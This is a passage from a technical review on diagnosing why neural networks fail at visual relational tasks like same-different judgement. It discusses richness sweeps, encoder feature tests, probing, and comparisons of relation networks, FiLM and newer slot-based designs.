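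On CIFAR-100, accuracy generally improved with richness up to γ = 0.1 and then dropped at γ = 1. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that the richest network overfitted because the task was complex and had few training images and classes. Work on ordinary image classification fits this explanation. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) reports that, with 10,000 training images, fully connected networks mostly did better with lazy training, whereas CNNs tended to do better when their features changed. Atanasov and colleagues supplied new images throughout training and found that richer networks usually matched or beat those with γ = 1 if they trained for long enough.

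Rich training can also lead a network to rely on a shortcut. In *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) used the first ten pixels of handwritten digit images to encode a label, which was correct in training but random in the test. When they trained all the layers of an MLP, it relied on the code and generalised poorly. When they trained only the last layer, it used the whole image and did better. A drop in accuracy at high γ is therefore a reason to look for shortcuts before giving up on rich training.

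### CNNs, transformers and other relations

No one appears to have published a γ sweep for CNNs or transformers on a same-different task. But Atanasov and colleagues could make MLPs, CNNs, ResNets and vision transformers lazy or rich by varying γ on ordinary image classification, and Chizat and colleagues found that standard CNNs did worse in the lazy regime. These results make it plausible that richness matters for CNNs on relational tasks, but they don't show how much.

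The closest evidence for transformers comes from a study of whether they can combine familiar operations in new ways. In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used four arithmetic operations, such as "add 5" and "subtract 2", applied two at a time. They trained transformers on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs and tested them on the other two. Transformers with small starting weights and strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, learned rules that worked on the new pairs, while those with large starting weights memorised the training examples.

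Smaller starting weights do not always help. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) trained small transformers on a similar task that combined two reorderings of a set of symbols. With moderate starting weights, all 12 runs scored at least 84% on new combinations. With weights about half that size, only 8 of 12 scored above 50%. The same total weight decay produced scores of 85% to 91% when applied in the middle of training, but only 10% to 15%, which is chance level, when applied at the beginning. An investigator who changes the starting weights should therefore keep the weight-decay schedule fixed.

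Some relations can be learned without rich training. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analysed models with fixed features on ordering tasks. After training on A > B and B > C, these models can infer A > C, because they only need to give each item a score and subtract one score from the other. Subtracting separate scores in this way cannot express the same-different relation. When one pair contradicted the ordering, success depended on how the features combined the two items. The results of a sweep on one relation are therefore a poor guide to the results on another.

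### Running the sweep

1. **Vary γ over several orders of magnitude**, for example 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and keep the network, images and starting weights the same. Subtract the output of a frozen copy of the untrained network, so that every run starts from an output of zero. Otherwise a small γ also magnifies the random initial output.
2. **Retune the learning rate for each γ.** For plain gradient descent, Atanasov and colleagues found that the best rate is proportional to γ² when γ is small and to γ<sup>2/depth</sup> when it is large, where depth is the number of weight layers. Going from γ = 1 to γ = 0.1 means dividing the rate by 100. Going from 1 to 100 in a five-layer network means multiplying it by about 6. Try a few rates on either side, and search separately for other algorithms such as Adam.
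3. **Train the rich networks long enough.** At high γ, the error often stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. During the flat stretch the features are already adapting.
4. **Measure how far the features moved**, using the same images before and after training.
5. **Test on unseen shapes**, and repeat the sweep with different numbers of training shapes. Choose γ and the stopping point on a separate set of held-out shapes, not on the test shapes.

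A network's features can change without becoming more useful, so measuring feature learning takes care. Nam and colleagues trained an MLP with strong weight decay and almost no learning. The similarity between its features before and after training fell from 1.0 to 0.20, but its accuracy stayed at chance. They propose comparing the last layer's features with the network's outputs instead. This measure is near 0 in a rich network, because the features contain little beyond what the outputs need. As they made training lazier in three steps, the measure rose from 0.05 to 0.11 to 0.56, while similarity to the starting features showed no consistent trend.

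*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) gives a similar warning. Test accuracy was nearly identical across five levels of richness, and ranking the levels by weight change sometimes gave the wrong order. For a two-layer MLP on a same-different task, a more direct check is whether the two halves of each unit's weights have become parallel or opposite.

| Result of the sweep | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| With the same training shapes, accuracy on new shapes rises with γ, and the features change more | Too little feature learning |
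| Accuracy on new shapes is poor at every γ but rises with the number of training shapes | Too little variety |
| Training accuracy is at chance only at high γ | Training too short, or a bad learning rate |
| Accuracy on new shapes falls at high γ, while training accuracy stays high | Overfitting or a shortcut |

### When a data shortage is really a feature-learning failure

A lazy network's learning curve looks just like one caused by a lack of variety in the training data. The network fits its training pairs, fails on new symbols and improves steadily as the number of symbols grows. More symbols would help, but so would a larger γ, which could reduce the number needed from thousands to fewer than ten. A rising curve therefore shows that more data would help, but not why the network needs so much.

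Tong and Pehlevan's own work may contain an example. Their 2024 MLP needed about 2,000 training symbols to become almost perfect on new ones, whereas three to five were enough for their rich MLP a year later. The two experiments differed in other ways, so richness may not account for the whole difference. Gülçehre and Bengio's structured network needed 80,000 images to do well on the pentomino test. Richer training might have let it learn from the first 20,000, but only a γ sweep could show whether it would.

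## Testing whether the features supplied are good enough

A γ sweep tests whether training changes a network's features enough. Many systems use one set of layers, the image encoder, to turn the image into features and another part to compare the objects. These systems can also fail because the encoder supplies poor features, even if the comparing part is sound.

Sometimes the features lack information the task needs. An encoder that averages its features over the whole image, for example, loses the objects' positions. In other cases the information is present but tangled. Suppose an encoder has one feature for each of Sort-of-CLEVR's 12 combinations of colour and shape. To match objects by colour, the comparing part has to learn that the red-square and red-circle features share a colour, and then learn the equivalent fact for each of the other five colours. More training examples can overcome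 tangling but not missing information.

Four tests help to find such problems.

| Test | What success suggests | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the image encoder on the task | The frozen features were inadequate | Other training settings may have changed too |
| Replace the image with a list of each object's true properties | The comparing part is sound | The list fixes several possible faults at once |
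| Give the network each object in a separate image | The network had trouble keeping objects apart | The architecture may have changed |
| Train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from the features | The features contain the information | The network may not use it |

### Unfreezing the image encoder

The attention system in the original CLEVR experiments used frozen ImageNet features. Santoro and colleagues trained their own version end to end, so the encoder's weights could change too.

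| Test accuracy on CLEVR (%) | Frozen encoder | Trained end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 68.5 | 76.6 |
| Attribute query | 85.3 | 82.6 |
| Attribute comparison | 52.3 | 75.4 |
| Counting | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| Existence | 71.1 | 82.7 |
| Number comparison | 73.5 | 77.4 |

Accuracy on attribute comparison rose by 23 points, while accuracy on attribute queries fell by about 3. The gain therefore did not come from the model generally getting better at reading the attributes of single objects. The encoder may have learned features that are easier to compare. But Santoro and colleagues also optimised the training settings, so we cannot tell from these results how much each change contributed.

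Two more runs would separate the effect of retraining the encoder from that of the new settings. One would use a frozen encoder with the new settings, and the other a retrained encoder with the old ones. To find where the benefit lies, an investigator could freeze the retrained encoder in a third run and train a new comparing part on its features. Equally good results would mean that the features had improved.

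### Replacing the image with a perfect description

Santoro and colleagues also replaced CLEVR's images with tables in which each row gives one object's coordinates, colour, shape, material and size. The relation network scored 96.4% from the tables and 95.5% from the images, so poor features can explain few of its errors on the images. The table version had at least twice as many units in each layer, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much accuracy was lost to perception. The image version also scored 96.8% on the validation set, above the table score.

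The test is more useful for a network that fails on images, because if the network also fails with a perfect description, poor perception cannot be the only cause. Santoro and colleagues saw a network fail with such a description in another experiment, which used no images. Ten balls moved on a table, some of them joined by invisible springs or rigid links. The input gave each ball's colour and its position at 16 successive moments. The relation network found all the connections in 93% of test scenes, while an MLP of comparable size did no better than chance. The MLP's failure must therefore come from its architecture, its training or a shortage of data.

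van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, found a case where a perfect description did help. They trained a version of the relation network on matrix puzzles with six candidate answers, using new puzzles throughout. When it had to learn from images, together with an untrained CNN, its average accuracy was poor even after 3.2 million puzzles. They attribute this to runs that got stuck giving every answer the same probability. When the network received the true properties of each panel instead, it did well after relatively few puzzles, so the comparing part was sound.

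Frozen features from pretrained encoders with the same architecture as the CNN also worked better than training from scratch. So the CNN could compute adequate features, but training on the puzzles often didn't produce them. For the same reason, the features may still be at fault even if unfreezing the encoder doesn't improve a network's performance.

A list of the objects' true properties supplies missing details, separates the objects and separates each object's attributes all at once, so a network's success with it does not show what was wrong with the encoder's features. To narrow this down, an investigator can degrade the list in one way at a time, such as by adding noise to the coordinates or merging colour and shape into a single code. If one of these changes brings back the original pattern of errors, the corresponding flaw in the encoder's features is a good candidate for the cause.

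*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* compares every encoder with two reference points, a model that receives only the question and one that receives the true properties of all visible objects. Encoders also produce different amounts of output, which changes how much computation the part of the model that does the comparing performs. The researchers added a layer that brings the outputs to the same size, so that an encoder could not score higher merely because its output led to more computation.

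The reverse test keeps the network's perception and replaces the comparing part with explicit logic. According to the survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), Amizadeh and colleagues developed a visual question answering method that separates the two in this way, so that researchers can evaluate each on its own.

### Telling tangled information from missing information

In their main experiment, van Steenkiste and colleagues tested whether tangled features slow learning. They trained 360 encoders to compress and reconstruct images, then trained ten relation networks on each encoder's frozen features. The encoders differed in how disentangled their features were, meaning how separately they represented properties such as size and colour.

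During roughly the first 640,000 puzzles, the best measures of disentanglement predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. After 3.2 million puzzles, disentanglement no longer predicted accuracy strongly, and reconstruction error was the better predictor. We would expect this if the part of the model that compares features gradually learned to cope with tangled ones but could not recover details that the encoder had lost. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with other encoders and also found that disentanglement helped only when there were few training examples.

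However, disentanglement may not be what matters. In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained 720 encoders, half with a method that does not aim at disentanglement, and 7,200 reasoning models. Accuracy depended less on disentanglement than on how well a linear model could read the objects' properties from the features. Among encoders closely matched on this measure, disentanglement added little. It seems to be enough for some weighted sum of the features to give an object's colour, even if no single feature does.

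To test the features in a failing network, an investigator can plot two learning curves for the same comparing part, one using the encoder's features and one using the true properties. If the curves meet as the training data increases, the features were probably tangled. If a gap remains after both curves level off, the features are probably missing information.

### Separating the objects beforehand

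Even when an encoder captures every detail, the network may not represent which details belong to which object. Kim and colleagues tested this with their PSVRT images of random pixel patches. They put each patch in its own image, at its original position, and passed the two images through two copies of the same CNN. A classifier then received both sets of features. This network, which they call Siamese, learned the same-different rule within 5 million images at every image size. When both patches were in one large image, many of the ordinary CNN's training runs never rose above chance accuracy. In informal tests, even a Siamese network with a single convolutional layer learned much faster than the ordinary CNNs.

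Separating the patches may help so much because the network can then subtract one patch's features from the other's. Suppose it sums one filter's responses over the whole image, so that the total doesn't depend on where a patch lies, and the totals for the two patches are *a* and *b*. With both patches in one image, the network gets only *a* + *b*, and a sum of 6 could come from identical patches (3 + 3) or different ones (5 + 1). With separate images, it can compute *a* − *b*, which is zero for identical patches wherever they lie. The same weights then work for every arrangement, unlike the subtraction templates that Kim and colleagues propose for ordinary CNNs.

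In the same calculation, if the filter adds up pixel values, *a* and *b* are the patches' pixel totals, which usually differ when the patches do. Some of the Siamese network's success may therefore come from the shortcut of comparing totals. Testing the network on pairs of different patches with equal totals would show how much.

Whether this experiment repairs perception or changes the architecture is partly a matter of where one draws the line. The convolutional layers have the same design as before, and the researchers did the work of finding the objects, which suggests a repair of perception. But the classifier now has a separate set of inputs for each object, so the wiring already determines what it should compare with what. Two controls would help:

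- Give both copies of the CNN the full, unseparated image. If the network still fails, the additional inputs alone do not explain the success.
- Put the two patches into separate colour channels of one image and train the ordinary CNN on it. If this works, information about which pixels belong together is enough, and the network doesn't need two separate paths.

Kim and colleagues present the network as evidence that separating objects helps, not as a solution to visual reasoning, since a solution would have to find the objects itself. The relation network does not do this reliably, because the image locations it compares may contain background, part of a patch or both patches. On PSVRT, the relation network too learned less often as the area grew, and never learned at 180 pixels.

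### Starting from a pretrained encoder

Pretraining is another way to supply better features, as Vaishnav and colleagues did with SVRT shapes. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues compared ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each starting with random weights, ImageNet pretraining or CLIP pretraining. CLIP trains an image encoder on 400 million captioned images so that each image's features resemble those of its own caption.

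They then trained all the weights on 6,400 same-different images and tested the networks on objects not in the training set. The table gives the median accuracy over five runs for networks trained on squiggles, which are outlines like those in SVRT. The last row is for a linear classifier trained on frozen CLIP features.

| Trained on squiggles, accuracy (%) | New squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs of objects |
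|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random start | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 48.3 |
| Transformer, random start | 51.7 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.8 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 95.4 | 65.8 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| Transformer, CLIP | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Transformer, CLIP, frozen | 81.9 | 51.1 | 55.8 | 52.7 |

The randomly initialised networks memorised their training images. Vaishnav and colleagues' ResNets learned every SVRT task from random weights with up to 120,000 images, so chance accuracy after training on 6,400 images is not an inherent limit. Pretraining reduced the amount of task data needed and, with CLIP, also let the networks apply the relation to new kinds of image. These results do not show which part of CLIP's training was responsible, because CLIP's training differs from ImageNet training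 in the number and range of images as well as in the use of captions.

The difference between the last two rows may arise because retraining improved CLIP's features for single objects, taught the transformer to compare them, or both. The linear classifier receives one set of features for the whole image and can only weigh and add them, so it can succeed only if the frozen layers have already compared the objects. It could therefore do poorly on new kinds of image even if CLIP's features for single objects were adequate.

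But one of the best network's five runs did much worse on the new kinds of image, although the runs differed only in the order of the training images. The network also often treated mirror images as the same object. When the "different" pairs were mirror images, its accuracy fell to 77% on squiggles and about 52% on characters and photographs.

It also answered "same" to almost every image in four of Puebla and Bowers's harder styles, which supports the suspicion that networks judge by rough resemblance. For rectangles, its average score for "same" was higher on identical pairs (3.82) than on different ones (3.45), so part of the problem was a badly placed cut-off. For connected squares, the averages were 3.73 and 3.76 respectively, so moving the cut-off would hardly have helped.

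### How pretrained transformers compare objects

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) examined how such transformers reach their answers. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, and in each layer every patch takes in information from others, a process called attention. In the CLIP transformer, patches in the first six layers attended mostly to other patches of the same object. Attention to the other object then peaked at around layer 6. Lepori and colleagues call these the perceptual and relational stages.

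To test what the perceptual stage produces, researchers looked for the parts of an object's features that encode its shape and its colour. They replaced each part with the corresponding part from another image and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. The swaps worked in the early layers, so the network represents shape and colour separately there and uses both. From layer 5 onwards, the swaps no longer worked.

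They also gave both objects invented colours or shapes. The network compared the objects well when the invented features were sums of familiar ones, but failed when they were random numbers. It had therefore done more than memorise particular objects, but its comparison still depended on features of a familiar kind.

Lepori and colleagues then tried to fix each stage in randomly initialised transformers. They added one training signal to make an early layer represent shape and colour separately, and another to make the layers attend first within objects and then between them. They used the same-different task and relational matching, a harder task in which the network must determine whether two pairs of objects show the same relation.

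| Task | Extra training signal | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | New shape-colour combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-different | None | 77.3 | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Same-different | Features | 97.3 | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Same-different | Attention | 95.6 | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Relational matching | None | 49.2 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Relational matching | Features | 53.9 | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Relational matching | Attention | 66.1 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
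| Relational matching | Both | 95.1 | 94.1 | 77.4 |

On the same-different task, either the feature signal or the attention signal was enough, so someone who tried only one might blame whichever stage it targeted, the features or the comparison. On relational matching, better features alone raised test accuracy by only 4 points, but the network needed them, because the attention signal alone left it at chance. A repair that does little by itself may therefore still be necessary. The two signals don't separate the stages perfectly, because the attention signal also affects the early layers.

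### Why a successful probe is not enough

Probing features takes much less work than swapping them. The investigator freezes the network, takes its features at some layer, and trains a small classifier to predict a property from them. For example, a probe that predicts each object's coordinates would provide the position check that Sort-of-CLEVR lacks. If a linear probe fails, the features may lack the information or encode it nonlinearly.

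A successful probe shows that the probe can extract the information from the features, but the network may not use it. Suppose the features are two numbers, *u* for colour and *v* for shape, and the network's answer depends only on *u*. A probe can read the shape from *v* perfectly, but changing *v* would never change the answer.

Something similar happened when Tartaglini and colleagues trained the CLIP transformer on coloured shapes. When pairs matched in colour and texture but differed in shape, it called 89% of them "same". After training on plain grey shapes, it did so for only 2%. Both networks started from the same pretrained features, which were evidently good enough for comparing shapes, but the first network's training hardly required it to compare them.

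Lepori and colleagues show that a network's features can contain information that the network doesn't use. In relational matching, the transformer must first determine whether each pair is the same or different. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe could classify pairs as same or different almost perfectly. They then added the probe's direction for "different" to the features of a "same" pair. At layer 5, this reliably made the network treat the pair as different. In deeper layers it did not, although the probe still worked there. As a control, they added the direction that matched the pair's actual relation, which had little effect.

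The judgement was therefore still present in the deeper layers, but changing it there no longer reliably changed the answer. Perhaps the network had already passed the judgement on to other patches. The same applies to large vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Anyone who probes one needs to change the information at the layer where the probe found it and see whether the answer changes.

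## Comparing architectures fairly

If a network still fails after changes to its training, data and features, its architecture is more likely to be the cause. The usual test is to train a network with a different architecture on the same task. But two networks rarely differ only in architecture, and any other difference between them can also explain the result.

### The relation network

Santoro and colleagues designed the relation network so that comparing objects is part of its wiring. Its formula is

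RN(*O*) = *f*( Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> *g*(*o*<sub>*i*</sub>, *o*<sub>*j*</sub>) ),

where *o*<sub>1</sub> to *o*<sub>*n*</sub> are the objects, each a list of numbers, and *f* and *g* are MLPs. The function *g* takes two objects and returns a list of numbers that describes how they are related. The network adds up these lists over all pairs, and *f* turns the total into an answer. In question answering, *g* also receives the question, so it can check for "same colour" in one case and "left of" in another.

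The network has to find the objects itself. A CNN reduces the image to a grid of cells, and each cell's features and coordinates together count as one object. For CLEVR, four layers that each halve the width take the image from 128 pixels across to an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 64 "objects" and 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs.

Sharing *g* across pairs should reduce the training data needed. Suppose an MLP receives six objects side by side and must detect whether any two have the same colour. It processes objects 1 and 2 with different weights from objects 3 and 4, so it must learn the same comparison again for each pair. By Santoro and colleagues' count, it must learn *n*² copies of one function. The relation network learns a single copy, and every image trains it on all *n*² pairs. This takes more computation, because *g* must run *n*² times per image.

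The relation network scored 95.5% on CLEVR overall and 97.1% on attribute comparison, where the retuned attention system scored 75.4%. It also exceeded 94% on Sort-of-CLEVR's relational questions, where the CNN with an MLP scored 63%. Santoro and colleagues infer that networks without a relational module struggle with such tasks, or "may even be completely incapable" of them.

The second half of that inference goes beyond the evidence. The MLP had more parameters than the relation network, so it was not too small. But Santoro and colleagues report results for only one training set size, 9,800 images. If sharing *g* reduces the data needed, the MLP should do worse at that size even if it could learn the task from more images.

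### FiLM: relational questions without a relational module

Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, tested whether CLEVR needs such a module at all. A FiLM layer changes the features of an ordinary CNN according to the question:

FiLM(F<sub>*c*</sub>) = γ<sub>*c*</sub> F<sub>*c*</sub> + β<sub>*c*</sub>.

F<sub>*c*</sub> is a feature map, which holds the value of one feature at every location in the image. A recurrent network takes the question as input and produces one scale γ<sub>*c*</sub> and one shift β<sub>*c*</sub> for each map. (This γ is unrelated to the richness setting.) If one map responds to red things and another to blue things, then for a question about red things the network might set γ to 5 for the first map and to 0 for the second, which switches the second map off. The same γ and β apply at every location, and the formula does not pair one object with another.

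FiLM scored 97.7% on CLEVR overall and 99.1% on attribute comparison, beating the relation network on both. That version used frozen ImageNet features, but a version trained from raw pixels scored almost as high (97.6%). Perez, de Vries and colleagues (2017) had already reached 97.6% with a closely related network in *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors*, and argued that visual reasoning does not require a specialised architecture.

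In one ablation, Perez and colleagues removed FiLM's 3 × 3 filters, which combine neighbouring cells, and the maps that supply each cell's coordinates. The network then processes each cell separately until a pooling step near the end, which keeps each feature's largest value across the image. This version still scored 95.3% on the validation questions, about 2 points below the full network.

The ablation leaves two places where the network could compare objects. The frozen features come from a ResNet with 101 layers, so each cell already contains information about a wide area around it. The MLP after the pooling step could also compare pooled features, such as the cube's size and the sphere's. A stricter version would use the CNN that Perez and colleagues trained from raw pixels. It reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 14 × 14 grid in four layers of 4 × 4 filters, which implies that each cell depends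 on a window of only 46 × 46 pixels. With the coordinate maps restored but the later 3 × 3 filters still absent, the network could compare distant objects only after pooling.

FiLM answers CLEVR's relational questions without a pairwise module, which shows that a network does not need one for questions like these. That conclusion holds even though FiLM and the relation network differ in other ways, but because of those differences, FiLM's two-point lead does not show that its architecture is better. FiLM used 4,096 recurrent units to process the question, while the relation network used 128, and FiLM also received larger images. Either difference could account for the lead.

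FiLM's score also does not show whether a pairwise module reduces the data needed, because both systems trained on CLEVR's full set of about 700,000 questions. It does not show that FiLM learned relations that transfer, either. When CLEVR's cubes and cylinders swapped colour palettes after training, FiLM's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 75.6%. Kuhnle and colleagues also found that one configuration of FiLM stayed at chance on relational captions.

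Perez and colleagues describe an image for which the earlier network correctly counted two yellow things and two cyan things. It was then asked whether there were as many yellow things as cyan ones, whether there were more, and whether there were fewer, and it answered "no" each time. The network's error rate was about 1.5% on questions that take up to 10 steps and about 5.5% on those that take 17 or more.

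### Why the relation network struggles with sameness

Kim and colleagues gave the relation network a task that Sort-of-CLEVR lacks, deciding whether two items are the same in both colour and shape. They made 12 datasets, each without one of the 12 colour-shape combinations, and tested the network on the combination left out. If cyan squares were left out, training still included cyan circles and green squares. Average training accuracy passed 80% within 50,000 examples and rose to about 90%, while accuracy on the left-out combination stayed at chance.

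The formula suggests why. Sharing *g* means the network doesn't have to relearn the comparison for each pair of locations, but *g* must still learn from examples which pairs of features count as the same. With only 11 items in training, it can learn 11 separate matches rather than a general rule. The lack of variety in the training data could therefore also explain the result. The test shows that a pairwise module alone doesn't give a network a general concept of sameness, but Kim and colleagues ran it only on the relation network, so it doesn't show whether a plain CNN would have done better or worse.

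The relation network also failed on PSVRT when the patches could fall anywhere in a large area, even though Kim and colleagues had given it the larger layer sizes from the original work. Memorising items cannot explain this failure, since 4-by-4 patches have 65,536 possible patterns. Kim and colleagues blame the cells, whose large, overlapping windows may contain two patches or only part of one, so *g* often compares things that are not objects.

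### Algorithmic alignment

In *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2019) developed a theory of which architecture suits which task. An MLP can represent any function that a relation network can, so the two can differ only in what they learn from a given amount of data. They propose that a network needs fewer examples if its parts match the steps of an algorithm that solves the task.

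To define this match, let *C*(*h*) be the number of examples a module needs to learn a function *h* with error below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. A network with *k* modules aligns with a task at value *M* if there are functions *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>*k*</sub> such that

1. putting these functions in place of the modules makes the network solve the task, and
2. *k* × max *C*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>) ≤ *M*.

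A small *M* means every step is easy to learn. When the task is to find the object farthest from the grey one, a relation network's *g* only has to learn to measure the distance between two objects, while an MLP has to learn the whole loop over objects as a single step.

By the theorem, a network that aligns with a task at value *M* can learn it from *M* examples, with ε and δ larger by at most a constant factor. The proof assumes that the modules train one after another, each with the correct output for its own step, as if *g* received the true distance for every pair. It also assumes that small changes in a module's inputs have only small effects. Ordinary training supplies only the final answer, and in the parity experiments that difference determined whether the network learned at all. Xu and colleagues study ordinary training through experiments and leave its theory to future work.

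One example is the task of adding up (*X*<sub>*i*</sub> − *X*<sub>*j*</sub>)² over all pairs of ℓ objects. The bound on the number of training examples needed is of order ℓ² times larger for an MLP than for a network that applies one shared function to every pair, which is a factor of about 625 for 25 objects. Both bounds are upper limits, so they do not prove that an MLP needs 625 times as much data. The MLP bound also builds on an analysis of very wide networks in the lazy regime, and an MLP trained in the rich regime might need far fewer examples.

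The experiments compare three kinds of network:

- an ordinary MLP
- Deep Sets, which applies one MLP to each object separately, adds up the results and passes the total to a second MLP
- graph neural networks, which update each object by applying a shared MLP to all its pairs, for one or more rounds (a relation network resembles the one-round version).

All the models received lists of the objects' true properties, so the comparison did not test perception. Xu and colleagues tuned every model until it fitted its training set perfectly, so a low test score reflects poor generalisation rather than a failure to fit the training data.

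One task was to find the difference between the highest and lowest values among 25 treasures, which requires no pairwise comparison. Deep Sets reached 96% accuracy, while the MLP reached 9%. Changing the input improved accuracy as much as changing the architecture. When Xu and colleagues sorted the treasures by value, the same MLP reached 100%, because it only had to subtract the first value from the last.

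Another task was to name the colours of the two treasures farthest apart. Deep Sets scored 21% and graph networks scored over 90%, while the best fixed guess would score about 6%. Deep Sets is badly suited to this task because its first step can only add up separate contributions from each object, and no such sum can equal the distance between two objects. Separately scored windows cannot express same-different for the same reason. The second MLP could in principle make up for this, but it would have to learn the whole search for the farthest pair.

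The most direct evidence comes from learning curves on a shortest-path puzzle. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the accuracy of a four-round graph network by 23 points and that of Deep Sets by 0.2 points.

The theory is harder to use for prediction. The standard algorithm for the puzzle needs seven rounds, but a network with four rounds did almost as well as one with seven (94% against 95%). Xu and colleagues explain this with a different algorithm, which searches from both ends. The predicted number of rounds therefore depends on which algorithm the investigator assumes, and for many visual tasks nobody knows which algorithm a network could be using.

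### Allowing only comparisons to pass

The relation network's *g* receives both objects' features in full, so it can memorise particular items. A stricter design passes on only the result of comparing the two objects. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) named this principle and reviewed a family of models that use it to learn abstractions from little data.

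Suppose an encoder gives objects A and B the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the later layers receive only the dot product of the two objects' features. This bottleneck keeps the later layers from memorising particular objects. A pair of identical objects gives 1 and a mixed pair gives 0, so the network learns to label 1 as "same". A new object C with features (0.6, 0.8) also gives 1 when paired with itself, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the network labels that pair correctly without having seen C. But C paired with B gives 0.8, and training on A and B alone does not determine whether the network will label 0.8 as "same".

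Many of these designs also try to separate the objects first, often with slot attention. The network starts with a small set of vectors, called slots, which compete for each location in the image. After a few rounds, each slot ideally represents one object.

The 2023 study by Puebla and Bowers tested several such designs, and no network did well on all 14 styles. All but the emergent symbol binding network had first reached about 99% validation accuracy on SVRT problem 1, so those networks started out nearly equal. On average over ten runs, slot attention and two networks that use attention to select objects tended to do better than ResNet-50 on the styles where ResNet-50 did worst. The new designs therefore seem to help, but not enough to make up for training in a single style.

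### Comparing objects bit by bit

A design from 2026 does much better on new objects. Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026), in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, describe SLOT-DWN, which works in four steps:

1. A frozen slot-attention encoder separates the objects, and the network puts them in order from top left to bottom right.
2. Each feature becomes a row of bits that record which thresholds it exceeds. With thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the value 0.6 becomes 110 and 0.3 becomes 100.
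3. For each pair of objects, small look-up tables compare matching bits. Each table receives one bit from the first object and the corresponding bit from the second, and all pairs share the same tables. A table that has learned to detect equality returns 1, 0 and 1 for the two codes above.
4. Further tables combine these results, and a count of the final bits gives the answer.

Eren and colleagues varied how many of 100 objects appeared in training on a same-different task. In the last two columns of the table, the test used only the remaining objects. OCRA compares slots and passes the results to a transformer. (One of the networks that Puebla and Bowers tested has the same name but a different design.)

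| Same-different accuracy (%) | 100 training objects | 15 training objects | 5 training objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.7 | 82.8 | 66.6 |
| Slots + relation network | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.3 |
| OCRA | 97.3 | 96.5 | 88.0 |
| SLOT-DWN | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.6 |

The networks differ little in the first column, but with five objects the best one beats the worst by 32 points. The three slot-based networks use a pretrained slot encoder, so the differences among them probably come from how they compare objects. ResNet-50 lacks that encoder, so its low score may reflect its features as much as its architecture. Eren and colleagues also took the figures for the other networks from an earlier paper, so the networks may not have been tuned equally.

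Their ablations on two harder tasks separate the effect of applying one shared function to all pairs from the effect of comparing matching bits. In the matching task, the network must find the pair of objects with the same relation as a given pair. In the missing-object task, it must complete a set of three objects.

| Version of SLOT-DWN, accuracy with 5 training objects (%) | Matching relations | Missing object |
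|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.5 | 84.4 |
| No shared comparison layer | 73.3 | 75.1 |
| Shared layer, learned wiring | 65.9 | 67.1 |
| Shared layer, random wiring | 60.1 | 63.5 |

A comparison layer that used only sharing, the relation network's principle, did worse than no comparison layer. The layer helped only when its wiring forced each table to compare inputs of the same kind.

This advantage doesn't extend to every relational task. On matrix puzzles with three rules and new shapes, SLOT-DWN scored 70.4%, below OCRA (76.9%) and another transformer-based network (78.3%). Comparing matching bits works well for judging sameness, but these puzzles also require a network to find several rules and combine them.

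### Looking at one part of the image at a time

In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that grow longer instead of using new shapes. In one, the network must say whether the number of pressed switches in an image is odd or even. In another, arrows link the switches, and each switch changes a running total in a way that depends on the earlier ones. Training images had 2 to 10 switches and the harder test images had up to 20.

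One recurrent network receives a small, sharp crop of the image and a wider, blurred one. It updates its memory, chooses where to look next and eventually answers. It stayed accurate with up to 20 switches. A vision-language model that received the whole image did well within the training range after fine-tuning, but got sharply worse beyond it.

These two systems differ in many ways, so Madan and colleagues also changed one part at a time. When they kept the recurrent network but added the full sharp image to the crops, accuracy stayed about the same within the training range but became poor on longer tasks. When they kept the sequence of crops but changed the network, ordinary recurrent networks handled longer tasks, while transformers and recurrent networks with linear updates did not. Both the input and the type of network affected performance on longer tasks, at least among the designs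 they tried.

The ranking reversed on a search task, in which the network had to find, for example, a red L among red Ts and green Ls. The model given the whole image did much better on this task, even with more distractors than in training, so neither architecture is better at visual reasoning in general.

Training the recurrent network also relied on ideal viewing paths and on the state of each switch as an extra label. Madan and colleagues gave the vision-language model the same information as text, which makes the comparison fairer. But the results do not show that the recurrent network could learn where to look from final answers alone.

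### Rules for a fair comparison

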